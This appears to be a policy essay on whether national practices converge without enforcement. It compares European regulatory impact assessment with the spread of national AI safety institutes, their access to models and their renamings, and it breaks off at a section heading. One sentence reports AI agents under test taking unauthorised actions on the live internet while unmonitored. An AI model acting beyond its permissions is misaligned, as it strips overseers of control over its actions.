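# Do National AI Safety Standards Converge Without Enforcement? Evidence from European Soft Law and from AI

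## What horizontal Europeanisation claims, and how convergence is measured

Europeanisation is the process by which European integration changes politics and policy inside European countries, and those countries shape European policy in turn. In 1994 the political scientist Robert Ladrech gave one of the earliest definitions, describing a gradual process through which the political and economic dynamics of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), become part of how national politics works. Later definitions are wider. In *The Europeanization of Public Policies*, Saurugger and Radaelli include the making and spread of informal rules, ways of doing things and shared beliefs as well as formal law, so carrying out EU decisions at home is only one part of the subject.

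Influence can run in three directions. When it runs top-down, the EU adopts a rule and national governments adjust to it. When it runs bottom-up, governments try to write their own practice into EU rules, because a state whose model becomes the common one has little to change. Bulmer and Padgett (2004), in *Policy Transfer in the European Union*, give an example from 1984, when a German official in the European Commission, the EU's executive, received the German law on industrial emissions with instructions to turn it into EU language.

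In the horizontal version, member states adopt policies and ways of making policy from one another without a binding order from above. Governments rely on soft law, meaning guidelines, codes, declarations and standards that states or firms are not legally bound to follow. They also rely on best-practice transfer, in which one country adopts a method that its officials judge to have worked in another, and on mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's rules, tests or certificates as good enough even though they differ from its own.

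Governments now share AI safety practice in a similar way. Several have set up AI institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced AI, and some of the institutes exchange methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025). Developers, the companies that train and release advanced models, have signed voluntary codes. These arrangements may make practices more similar, or only the names that governments give them. Europe has several decades more evidence on this than AI policy does.

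### Transfer and convergence

Countries can keep borrowing policies from one another, as the horizontal account describes, without becoming alike. *Cross-national policy convergence* (Knill 2005) distinguishes transfer from convergence. Transfer is a process in which policymakers in one country use knowledge of a policy in another. Convergence is an outcome, an increase over time in how similar policies are across a set of countries. Knill writes that transfer "might, but need not" lead to convergence. A government may alter what it borrows, sometimes profoundly, or learn from a foreign programme by studying it closely and deciding against it.

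Countries can also adopt similar policies without borrowing from each other. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, compare this to people opening their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. Many governments face the same few AI models at about the same time, so similar testing regimes do not by themselves show that one government learned from another.

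The horizontal account describes how policies spread from one country to another. Whether this spread makes national policies converge is a separate question, and the European literature is divided on it.

### Two predictions about voluntary exchange

Bulmer and Padgett grade policy transfers on a four-point scale. The strongest outcome is emulation, where a country copies a foreign policy more or less intact. Synthesis combines elements from two or more countries. Influence is weaker, with the foreign example only inspiring a policy that officials design afresh or build from domestic materials. A transfer is abortive when domestic opponents block it. They hypothesise that transfer is generally stronger where the institutions around it are denser, with more rules, more powerful EU bodies and usable penalties or incentives.

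They therefore expect outcomes between emulation and synthesis where the EU can give orders. They expect influence at best, and many abortive transfers, under what they call "facilitated unilateralism", where governments keep their sovereignty and the EU only brings them together.

Their evidence for the coercive half is fairly strong. In a series of disputes over French subsidies, the Commission used its power to stop state aid or demand its repayment. The French government lost the case on its textile industry before the European Court of Justice and retreated in the others. Within a few years, French officials took for granted European rules that parts of the administration had previously ignored. But even binding law leaves room for variation. EU directives, which each state must write into its own law, were specific on telecommunications and looser on electricity, so national systems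 for regulating electricity stayed more diverse.

Bulmer and Padgett study voluntary exchange in justice and home affairs, where police, immigration and customs officials had met in working groups for years. The officials developed a habit of cooperation, but national asylum procedures still differed widely, and joint initiatives against organised crime led to few or no reforms of national investigating and prosecuting authorities.

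Bulmer and Padgett concede that this part of their test was unsatisfactory, because they could not say precisely how institutionalised each voluntary arrangement was. A second difficulty, which they mention but do not quite treat as one, is that governments choose voluntary coordination for sensitive subjects on which they will not accept orders, and national practice on these subjects tends to be entrenched. The weak results in asylum policy may therefore owe as much to the nature of asylum policy as to the lack of sanctions.

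Knill and Lenschow (2005) predict nearly the opposite in *Coercion, Competition and Communication*. They start from what a national bureaucracy wants under each kind of pressure. An agency that receives a binding rule wants to comply while changing its own routines as little as possible. It usually can, because the EU checks whether a state has complied formally and on time but gives little attention to how its offices are organised. Knill and Lenschow therefore expect coercion to bring little institutional change and little convergence. They call this a paradox because governments use binding law when they most want uniformity, yet it does little to make their administrations uniform.

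A 1985 directive on environmental assessment shows the pattern. It required the authorities that approve certain projects to consider the likely effects on air, water, soil, wildlife and human health, which called for offices that could judge all these effects together. German authorities fitted the assessments into their existing permit procedures, which still treated each medium separately. British and French authorities added them to local planning without improving coordination among the offices responsible. But Britain reformed its administration deeply while applying some other environmental directives, which Knill and Lenschow attribute to the Thatcher government's general overhaul of the state. Their explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact.

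Communication works on a different motive. Officials who meet regularly in expert networks can watch their counterparts, and their counterparts can watch them. They have to defend their arrangements before an informed audience, with peer reviews, league tables and published examples of best practice as the evidence, and the safest defence is to resemble the model that the audience admires. Here Knill and Lenschow expect moderate institutional change and moderate to high convergence. The pull should be stronger when many countries have already adopted the model, when officials are unsure what works, and when they are short of time. (Only competition between national systems, for instance to keep a country's hauliers in business, gets a higher rating.)

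Knill and Lenschow's best evidence comes from environmental policy in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that works in this field largely through reviews and recommendations. From the 1970s, environment ministries, national environmental plans and instruments such as pollution taxes spread across the industrialised countries, and once a critical mass had adopted a model, others followed quickly. But before the 1970s most states had no deeply rooted system of environmental administration to defend. In welfare policy, where existing systems were more established, Italy appeared to adopt the EU's framework on social inclusion but then failed to integrate it into existing policy processes. This is nominal adoption, in which a government takes over the name or formal text of a practice without carrying it out. Knill and Lenschow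 use these cases to show that their hypotheses are plausible, and do not claim to have tested them systematically.

The two predictions conflict less on coercion than they seem to, because they concern different things. Bulmer and Padgett ask how faithfully a policy is transferred, while Knill and Lenschow ask whether national administrations change their structures and habits. A directive can impose the same limit on a pollutant in every member state without changing any state's inspectorate. Knill's own work supports this reading. In the same year, he and Holzinger predicted that binding international law would make national policies more alike, and even more so where a body like the EU could enforce it. That prediction was about the programmes governments adopt, not the offices that run them.

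The same distinction narrows the dispute over voluntary exchange but does not settle it. Officials anxious about their standing among peers could create the same kind of office everywhere and still use it to run quite different policies. But Knill and Lenschow expect convergence to extend beyond offices to procedures, regulatory style and even relations between the state and society. On these, one side of the dispute expects faint influence and the other expects substantial convergence.

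Holzinger and Knill divide communication into several kinds of behaviour. A government may look abroad for a solution to a problem of its own (lesson-drawing). Experts from many countries may work out a solution together and take it home. An international body may promote a model and press governments that depart from it to justify themselves. Or a government may copy what most others do because it wants to conform or fears being left behind, which Holzinger and Knill call emulation. (Bulmer and Padgett use that word for any close copy, whatever the motive.) A country that copies in order to conform has little reason to ask whether the model works, or to carry it out if appearing to do so satisfies its peers. Holzinger and Knill also expect more convergence among countries with close cultural ties, and less where the model would require difficult changes to existing institutions.

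### Measuring convergence

The most common measure is sigma-convergence, named after the Greek letter for the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how far countries are spread around their average. It is the square root of their average squared distance from that average. Countries have converged if the standard deviation is smaller at the end of a period than at the beginning.

Suppose three countries require 0, 10 and 20 days of safety testing before a developer may release an AI model. The average is 10 days and the standard deviation is about 8.2. The standard deviation falls to about 1.6 whether the requirements move to 8, 10 and 12 days, to 18, 20 and 22, or to 0, 2 and 4. The degree of convergence is the same in all three cases, but the average stays at 10 days in the first, rises to 20 in the second and falls to 2 in the third. Holzinger and Knill call this movement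 of the average the direction of convergence. Degree and direction are independent, so one can't be inferred from the other. They also report scope separately, meaning how many countries and policies a given mechanism affects, because a small group can grow closer together while moving away from everyone else.

Sigma-convergence has competitors. Knill lists three:

- Beta-convergence occurs when laggards catch up with leaders by changing faster.
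- Gamma-convergence concerns changes in how countries rank against one another.
- Delta-convergence occurs when countries move closer to some exemplary model.

These measures can give conflicting results from the same facts. If a laggard goes from 2 days of testing to 16 while a leader goes from 8 to 9, the laggard has changed far more, yet the gap between them has grown from 6 days to 7. Ten countries could also agree perfectly with one another while ignoring the recommended model. Holzinger (2006), in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis*, warns that whether a study finds convergence, divergence or no change depends very much on the measurement concept it uses. Some of the disagreement among European scholars probably comes from using different measures.

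### Talk, decisions, actions and results

Researchers also have to choose what to measure. The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson observed that organisations routinely say one thing, decide another and do a third, often because this helps them satisfy people who want incompatible things. In *Clarifying Convergence*, Pollitt (2002) used Brunsson's distinction between talk, decisions and actions as three levels of convergence. He added results as a fourth, because even a reform that officials carry out vigorously may not have the effect they intended. Countries can converge at any of these levels by using the same vocabulary, announcing the same reforms, working in similar ways or getting similar results.

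Pollitt hypothesises that convergence shrinks sharply from each level to the next. This is partly because ministers get headlines when they announce a reform, and have probably moved on by the time auditors find, four or five years later, that it has not worked. For example, Britain adopted a citizen's charter, a public statement of the standards that people may expect from public services, in 1991. France adopted one in 1992, and Belgium and Italy in 1993. This was rapid convergence at the level of decisions, but the Italian charter had so little effect that the government relaunched it in 1995, and in a survey three years later most Italians could not remember hearing of it.

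The levels also differ in how hard they are to study, which biases the evidence. A researcher can collect official decisions at a desk. Learning what offices do in practice takes fieldwork, access and several languages, and comparing results across countries takes expensive evaluations that governments seldom commission. One project on audit offices in five European states found it much easier to compare what the offices said they did than to count how often they used particular techniques. Pollitt concludes that the literature, which focuses more on decisions, has probably overstated convergence. This seems right, but the same shortage of fieldwork leaves differences in practice poorly documented too, and Pollitt offers the claim as a hypothesis to be tested. Convergence also doesn't always move through the levels in order. Local offices may finally be mastering a system, and growing more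 alike in how they use it, just as political leaders in different capitals move in new directions.

Holzinger and Knill chose to study policy decisions because governments control what they adopt much more directly than they control its effects. They say that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of implementing it.

A hypothetical example shows how much the levels can differ. Each of ten countries either requires developers to test an advanced AI model before release or does not. The ten countries make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and a pair matches if both countries have the requirement or both lack it. If four countries have it, they form 6 matching pairs and the other six countries form 15, so 21 of the 45 pairs match. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

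| Ten hypothetical countries | Countries answering yes | Matching pairs, out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a test, at the start | 4 | 21 | 47% |
| Requires a test, some years later | 8 | 29 | 64% |
| Carries the test out, some years later | 3 | 24 | 53% |
| No country requires a test | 0 | 45 | 100% |

The countries' laws have converged, with the share of matching pairs rising from 47 to 64 per cent. If only three of the eight carry out the test, 53 per cent of pairs match in practice. Whether practice has converged depends on where it began. If only one of the original four was testing, 36 pairs (80 per cent) matched in practice at the start. Practice would then have diverged while the law converged, even though three times as many countries now test.

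The countries in the last row are the most alike and the least safe. None of the ten has a requirement, so every pair matches. If a campaign persuades five of them to adopt one, similarity falls to 20 of the 45 pairs, or 44 per cent, the lowest possible figure. A yes-or-no policy that spreads from zero makes countries less alike until half of them have it. The standard deviation shows the same pattern, since it also peaks at the halfway mark. Much AI safety practice is new enough that an early count may show divergence while the practice is spreading successfully. Similarity should therefore be reported alongside the number of countries that follow the practice.

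### Where the European comparison strains

Both predictions about voluntary exchange are based on states that also share a legal order. EU law takes direct effect in the member states and overrides national law. As Holzinger and Knill point out, the Court of Justice enforces it, the Commission monitors compliance to some extent, and a state that persists in a breach may face financial penalties. These powers are used regularly. Bulmer and Padgett report that the Commission was examining 3,360 possible infringements at the end of 2001. Soft law does not draw on such powers directly, but the governments that use it know that a subject now covered by guidelines could become the subject of a directive. Political scientists call the effect of such a threat on voluntary cooperation the shadow of hierarchy. EU governments also belong to a single market, in which domestic firms can lose business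 because of a clumsy national rule.

Most AI institutes are not regulators. When one institute adopts another's evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves), the adopting institute changes its own practice, but a developer's conduct changes only if the developer agrees or another authority intervenes. Outside the EU, there is also no common court or single market to support the exchange between institutes.

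This weakens the analogy more for Bulmer and Padgett's prediction than for Knill and Lenschow's. If transfer depends on dense institutions, as Bulmer and Padgett hold, exchange among AI institutes should achieve even less than the EU's softer forms of coordination. The mechanism that Knill and Lenschow describe needs only officials who meet often and care what their counterparts think, and it works best where no country has an old system to protect. Few countries have an old system for testing advanced AI, because government testing is new.

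## Regulatory impact assessment: one label, different practices

In a regulatory impact assessment, officials estimate the likely effects of a proposed law or regulation before the government adopts it. The practice spread in Europe under the conditions in which Knill and Lenschow expect voluntary exchange to work. Officials from different countries discussed it at regular meetings, and most governments had no earlier version of their own to defend.

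Governments use the name "regulatory impact assessment" for full cost-benefit analyses, compliance cost assessments and checklists. If a ministry wanted to require smoke alarms in rented homes, officials doing a full cost-benefit analysis would compare the money value of the deaths and damage prevented with the price of the alarms. In a compliance cost assessment, they would estimate only what landlords would have to spend. With a checklist, they might just tick a box to confirm that they had thought about small landlords. De Francesco (2012), in *Diffusion of Regulatory Impact Analysis Among OECD and EU Member States*, calls the procedure "not a precise model but an administrative principle".

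### How it spread

De Francesco traced the adoption of regulatory impact assessment in 38 countries from 1968 to 2006, covering the 27 EU members of 2007 and 11 other OECD members. The United States adopted it first, in 1971, and by the mid-1990s only nine of the 38 had done so. Adoption accelerated from 1995 to 1999, coinciding with an OECD recommendation that ministers signed in 1995, and again from 2003 to 2006, after the European Commission introduced its own system in 2002. At the end of 2006 only Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta had not adopted it. The share of country pairs with the same status, adopter or non-adopter, rose from 63 per cent when there were nine adopters to 85 per cent at the end of 2006.

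No EU law obliged member states to assess the impact of their own draft laws, but in 2001 a high-level EU group on better regulation advised them to do so, and the Commission encouraged them to set up systems like its own. From 1999, national officials met twice a year as the Directors and Experts of Better Regulation to compare their programmes and discuss best practice. According to Radaelli's *How Context Matters* (2004), most of the ideas came from the OECD, and the EU meetings gave officials another place to discuss them.

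Adoption was not voluntary everywhere. Lianos, Fazekas and Karliuk, in *Cross-national diffusion in Europe*, report that Croatia had to introduce impact assessment to receive a World Bank loan, and that the Commission monitored its progress closely before it joined the EU. The Commission put less such pressure on the Central and Eastern European states that joined earlier, because the EU did not yet have a well-developed system itself.

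De Francesco also estimated what made a country more likely to adopt regulatory impact assessment in any given year. Neither openness to trade nor the amount of American investment had a detectable effect. The longer a government had taken part in the OECD and EU networks of regulatory officials, the more likely it was to adopt. But most countries in the networks are also close neighbours, so the influence of meetings is hard to separate from that of geography. When the model includes both network participation and geography, the network effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

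OECD peer reviews, which publicly assess a country's regulatory system, made no difference to whether countries adopted regulatory impact assessment. This counts against Knill and Lenschow's expectation that officials conform partly because informed outsiders are judging them. Discussion with colleagues seems to have mattered more than published reviews, at least for the decision to adopt.

### What became alike and what did not

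Radaelli (2005), in *Diffusion without convergence*, argued that this borrowing had not made national practice similar. Of the four levels of convergence, governments had clearly converged only at the level of talk. They shared a vocabulary of "better regulation" and "regulatory quality". Every EU government had formally committed to some form of impact assessment, and none argued for a different approach. But in 2003, when the EU had fifteen members, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and Spain had got no further than pilot projects, and there was no information on France or Portugal.

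Among the governments that went beyond pilots, some estimated compliance costs, others used checklists, and only a few carried out full cost-benefit analysis. In some countries the procedure existed only on paper, and in others officials used the term "impact assessment" for a basic count of administrative burdens. Lianos and colleagues found that the number of countries that had adopted impact assessment persistently exceeded the number that had a manual for it, a central body to check its quality, or a rule requiring it for every government bill.

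Radaelli's and De Francesco's accounts differ partly because they count different things. Italy adopted the procedure in 1999, and De Francesco's data list it as an adopter. Yet De Francesco's *Indicators for an Effective Implementation of Regulatory Impact Analysis* describes Italian implementation about ten years later as still embryonic, with the experimental phase only recently over.

De Francesco explains the gap by what each step demands of a government. A minister who endorses an OECD declaration looks modern to foreign colleagues and to business at home, and gives up almost nothing. Writing guidelines takes some coordination. Then the government has to hire or train economists, which costs money and can cause friction in ministries staffed by lawyers. Each serious analysis takes time, and publishing it gives opponents of the rule material to attack it with. According to the surveys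 De Francesco cites, only 15 of 33 OECD and EU countries were producing assessments systematically.

### How national context changed the procedure

Radaelli attributes the differences to four features of national politics: the type of bureaucracy, the government's capacity to handle conflicts over who gains and loses, how policy is made, and what the people involved want. The 2004 version of the argument divides context slightly differently but contains most of the detail.

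The United States is an example of the first of these, and Denmark of the third. In the United States, independent agencies write the assessments and a central office monitors them. Both employ many economists, and they mainly examine whether a rule is efficient. Denmark has a corporatist tradition, in which the government negotiates policy with organised interests such as employers and unions, and it made impact assessment part of that negotiation. Where governments work this way, officials may never calculate whether a rule's benefits justify its costs, and instead produce partial estimates that the parties use to bargain. In countries such as France, Germany and Italy, civil servants were more often trained in public law and tended to treat an assessment as one more procedure to follow correctly.

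Conflicts over who gains and who loses from a rule are a different problem. An economist can estimate that a rule will cost one industry a great deal and benefit everyone else a little, but the estimate does not determine whether the government should accept that trade-off. If a government has no political way to settle such conflicts, impact assessment will mostly expose them.

Radaelli illustrates the role of preferences with Italy, where a small group of policy advisers and a motivated minister introduced the procedure under pressure from the OECD. Business, civil society and academics showed little interest, so nobody outside the government pressed for better assessments, and the effort lost momentum.

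Denmark and Italy both departed from the American model, but only Italy looks like a case of nominal adoption. Danish officials did use the procedure, though for a purpose its American designers did not intend. The two cases also suggest why Knill and Lenschow's conditions were not enough. Although few countries had an old system of impact assessment to protect, the new procedure still had to fit into each country's established way of making laws.

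Radaelli's explanation is persuasive case by case but hard to test. The four features are broad, and with so few countries, one of the features will nearly always fit a known result. Radaelli also mainly shows that countries differed in the early 2000s, when many programmes were new, not whether they were becoming more or less alike. Most of them had done no impact assessment before then, so some early divergence was almost unavoidable.

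### Three tests for nominal adoption

To find out whether an assessment is more than a label, Radaelli borrows three tests from the economists Harrington and Morgenstern.

A content test examines the document using the information available when officials wrote it. For the smoke alarm rule, a researcher would look for a baseline (how many fires to expect without the rule), a discount rate (how much less a future benefit counts than a present one), and a check on how far the result depends on uncertain assumptions. An outcome test compares the prediction with what later happened, for instance whether the alarms cost as much and prevented as many deaths as the ministry predicted. A function test checks whether doing the assessment affected the rule or the quality of regulation in general.

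A nominal adopter can pass the first two tests. Officials can fill in every section of a template after the minister has decided, and the document will pass a content test. They can also produce an accurate cost forecast that everyone ignores. The function test comes closest to detecting nominal adoption, whether of impact assessment or of a newer form such as an AI institute, but it is the hardest to carry out because it requires some idea of what the government would have done otherwise. Radaelli adds that different people favour different tests. A civil servant is likely to ask whether colleagues followed every step, while an economist wants to know whether the economy is better off, so a government can report success on the test that suits it.

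### Did practice catch up?

If the differences Radaelli found were only a delay, later evidence should show practice becoming more alike.

Lianos and colleagues in effect ran a very large content test. They sampled assessments published between 2006 and mid-2012 in 21 European jurisdictions, including the Commission, and trained coders recorded up to 125 features of each of 2,046 documents. The best type, which they call symbiotic, covered many kinds of impact, used sophisticated analysis, reported extensive consultation and gave figures for both costs and benefits. The average number of assessments per country rose from 151 in 2006 to an annual rate of 277 in 2012. But shallow ones made up 60 to 70 per cent of the total throughout, so governments were producing many more assessments, but the typical one was no deeper. Some national samples are small (19 documents from the Netherlands, 15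 from Bulgaria), so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single country's result.

By this study's count, countries that started impact assessment in 2007 or later generally produced shallower assessments. France and the Czech Republic were exceptions, and both were among the five largest publishers of symbiotic assessments. Since 2009, the leaders of a French parliamentary chamber have been able to keep a government bill off the agenda if its assessment is missing or poor. The Czech government moved its impact assessment unit from a ministry to the central government office and gave an independent committee a role in approving its legislative plan. The committee began cooperating with its German, Dutch, Swedish and British counterparts only in 2012, when the reform was already well under way. Two countries are weak evidence, but both had deeper assessments and a domestic body that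 could check the ministries, while the EU still had no power to enforce the practice.

De Francesco (2010), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Policy Diffusion*, found something similar across the 38 countries. Contact between governments helped explain whether a country adopted impact assessment, but had only a marginal effect on how fully the country implemented it. The study found little sign that adopters discussed what they had learned from using it. Early adoption was the best predictor of full implementation, so late starters may just have needed more time.

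The OECD's *Foundations and general trends in better regulation* (2025) scores all 27 EU members on how many of the OECD's recommended practices they follow. All 27 now include impact assessment in their regulatory strategies, but oversight varies. In 22 of them, a body outside the responsible ministry reviews the quality of assessments for primary laws (acts of parliament, not the detailed regulations issued under them), and in 11 the oversight body can send an inadequate assessment back. Malta, one of the three countries without the procedure in 2006, introduced it for primary laws in 2021.

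Scores vary less between countries for primary laws than for detailed regulations, and the OECD takes this as a sign of "a degree of convergence". But it warns that its scores record whether the basic elements of a system exist and are in use, and do not assess quality in depth. Average scores have improved only slightly since 2021, with the least improvement in oversight, which was already the weakest area.

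The countries that had only pilots in 2003 have since diverged. Italy now publishes both compliance figures for impact assessment and reports on how well the system performs, while Greece, Ireland, Luxembourg and Spain publish neither. But Denmark, which had already gone beyond pilots in 2003, publishes neither as well, so missing statistics are weak evidence that a government isn't carrying out impact assessments.

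The evidence on depth supports Radaelli more clearly. The OECD's *Putting people at the core of regulatory design* (2025) reports that more than three-quarters of member states systematically quantify the costs of proposed rules, but just over half do not do the same for the benefits. This has changed little since 2017. In 2022 the OECD found that finished assessments still varied significantly in format and depth, partly because officials in several countries could decide how much analysis a proposal deserved.

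Radaelli's finding is therefore weaker for formal requirements and review bodies, which converged over about two decades even though the EU had no power to require it. Knill and Lenschow predicted roughly this kind of change. For the analysis itself, the outcome is closer to Bulmer and Padgett's expectation of "influence" at best.

None of these studies is a proper function test. The closest is a remark in the OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2025* (2025) that governments still do not consistently consider alternatives to the rule they have in mind. The OECD takes this to suggest that governments use evidence to justify policies rather than to choose them. This is an inference from how governments prepare rules, and confirming it would require studies of individual decisions.

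## National AI institutes: what has been copied and what has not

Impact assessment took 35 years to reach nearly every country in the EU and the OECD, but AI institutes spread much faster. The American and British governments announced theirs in the first two days of November 2023, around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan set one up in February 2024, Singapore in May, and Canada and South Korea in November. France and India followed in January 2025, so eight governments had an institute within fifteen months. In June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create one too, as Wählisch reports in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026).

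### Who copied whom

The first two governments to announce AI institutes probably did not copy each other. They made their announcements a day apart, at the same summit and in response to the same few models. Holzinger and Knill compare this kind of parallel response to people opening umbrellas in the same rain. Britain had a head start, though, because its institute grew out of a task force to which the government had committed £100 million earlier in 2023.

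Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India all called their new bodies AI safety institutes, which suggests that they were copying an existing model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says that it agreed in April 2024 to build compatible testing capability with its American counterpart and had announced a partnership with Canada's institute by that May. It also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now run it.

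A shared tool is better evidence of transfer than a shared name, because one government must have taken something from another. But two institutes can use the same software to test for quite different things.

Governments organised their institutes in different ways rather than copying a single model. Britain put its institute inside a ministry, and the United States put its own in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Japan used a public agency that promotes information technology. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea put its institute in a state electronics laboratory. France created no new legal entity and asked existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and a national computer science institute, to work together. India planned a central hub linked to universities and other partners. On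 Bulmer and Padgett's scale this is closer to influence than to emulation, because each government took the idea and adapted it to its own institutions.

It is also hard to say how many institutes there are, because membership of the international network is an unreliable guide. In November 2024 the British institute counted ten such bodies in the network, but at least two of the members had only promised to create one. France created its institute in January 2025, and Australia announced one in late 2025. India has an institute but is not among the members listed in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

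### Six institutes compared

The table compares six institutes. The British and American entries are for 2026. The others mostly give the terms on which governments set up their institutes in 2024 and 2025, so their budgets and staff may have changed since.

| Country | Legal basis | Budget and staff | Power to compel access | Testing before release | What it publishes | Link to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
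| UK | Directorate of a ministry | Over 100 technical staff | None | Yes, if developers agree | Trends across models, some results for named models | No formal link |
| US | Centre in a standards agency | $11.0m; $28.0m requested for 2027 | None of its own | Yes, if developers agree | Guidance, assessments of named models | No formal link; advises other agencies |
| Singapore | Centre at a public university | S$50m for the host centre (2022) | None | Only if developers agree | Research, joint test results | Digital regulator helps fund it |
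| South Korea | Part of a state laboratory; the AI law in force since 2026 provides for it | About 30 staff planned at launch | None of its own | Only if developers agree | Joint test results | Supports the ministry that enforces the AI law |
| Canada | Programme of the industry ministry | C$50m over five years | None | Only if developers agree | Research it funds, joint test results | No formal link |
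| France | Existing state bodies working together | Staff of those bodies | None of its own | Only if developers agree | Joint test results | Helps authorities apply AI rules |

The six institutes are most alike in the column on compulsory access, because none of them has that power, just as the hypothetical countries were alike in having no testing requirement. A government can set up a research body with little more than a budget and a minister's signature, but a power to demand unreleased models requires legislation and will meet opposition from the companies concerned. Governments may have copied the easier part of the idea first, as many did with impact assessment.

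The institutes differ much more in resources. The British institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its parent ministry, DSIT (2026). Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year. The American centre is small for a country with most of the leading developers. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11.0 million. IFP, a think tank, counts about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year, slightly less than the administration has requested for 2027.

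A minister can also change the American centre fairly easily. The commerce secretary set its present tasks by directive in 2025. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft in Congress, has a section on the centre, which suggests that some legislators want to give it a firmer legal basis.

### Britain's access depends on consent

The British institute has gone furthest in testing models before release, so it is the best example of what an institute can do without legal powers. It is a directorate of the science and technology ministry, and no law requires developers to give it their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on the goodwill of the leading laboratories, a dependence that only legislation could change.

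In September 2026 this arrangement broke down for a time. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, as Stan reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to be sure that American models were secure before partners received them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to a set of American organisations. Kelly reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

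The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, and The Straits Times carried the story as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access.

The institute therefore depends on more than a developer's goodwill. Anthropic said publicly that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad, but the institute lacked the consent of that government, which had real leverage. Earlier in the year, Stan notes, the United States had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. After that, a developer has good reason to treat a request from the same government as more than a request. This is something like a shadow of hierarchy, but here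 it weakened cooperation between institutes.

A British law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could require developers to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but if Washington forbade them to send it abroad, they might delay the British release. This episode fits well with Bulmer and Padgett's expectation that exchange between sovereign governments stays fragile. Officials in the two institutes had worked together since 2024, but their cooperation was not enough to maintain access to the models.

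On 12 October, a day after the news of the reversal, the AI Security Institute set out its plans for working with industry. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". This had no legal effect, because the institute is a directorate without statutory powers and could not impose requirements even if it wanted to. The statement does make clear that the institute is not asking for that role, but it does not bind ministers or Parliament, who could still legislate.

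Wählisch sees a further problem with voluntary access. An institute that criticises a developer too forcefully may lose access to its next model, and a company can cite government testing in its own reports without saying what the testers found or how it responded. This is an argument about incentives, and outsiders could hardly tell if an institute had softened its findings. The British institute has been open about its own failures, disclosing in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet and that its staff had given them internet access without actively monitoring them. But that disclosure did not carry the same risk of displeasing a developer as a damning report on an unreleased product would.

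Open-weight models make a useful comparison because anyone can download and test them without the developer's agreement. The British and American bodies have both assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model were about as capable in cybersecurity as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For the most advanced closed models, what the two bodies can compare depends on the access developers have given each of them.

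### Changes of name and mission

The two original institutes have dropped the word "safety" that other governments copied from them. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work has stayed broader than its new name suggests. Its stated mission is still to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it has since published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people.

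The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) told its advisers that the center would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. Its evaluations were to focus on what the government called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and track international competition.

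Britain and the United States both moved towards national security within four months of each other, but they differ over regulation. The American centre's remit includes protecting companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that the centre's aims in the international network include reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. An institute with this remit can agree with foreign colleagues on how to measure a model while opposing any rule that would make developers act on the results.

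The United States renamed its centre for a second time in 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order told agencies to use the new term and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

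Its remit has hardly changed this time. The tasks on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely match the 2025 list as summarised by SSTI, an organisation that follows American innovation policy, and in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The main difference is that "SI" has replaced "AI". The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations and works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the centre tests existing commercial systems. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies were still using the old term.

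The 2026 renaming is nearly the reverse of nominal adoption, since it changed the name without changing the practice. The American and British bodies' tasks remained about as similar as before, though a researcher who compared only their names would conclude that the two had moved further apart that autumn.

### Germany starts late

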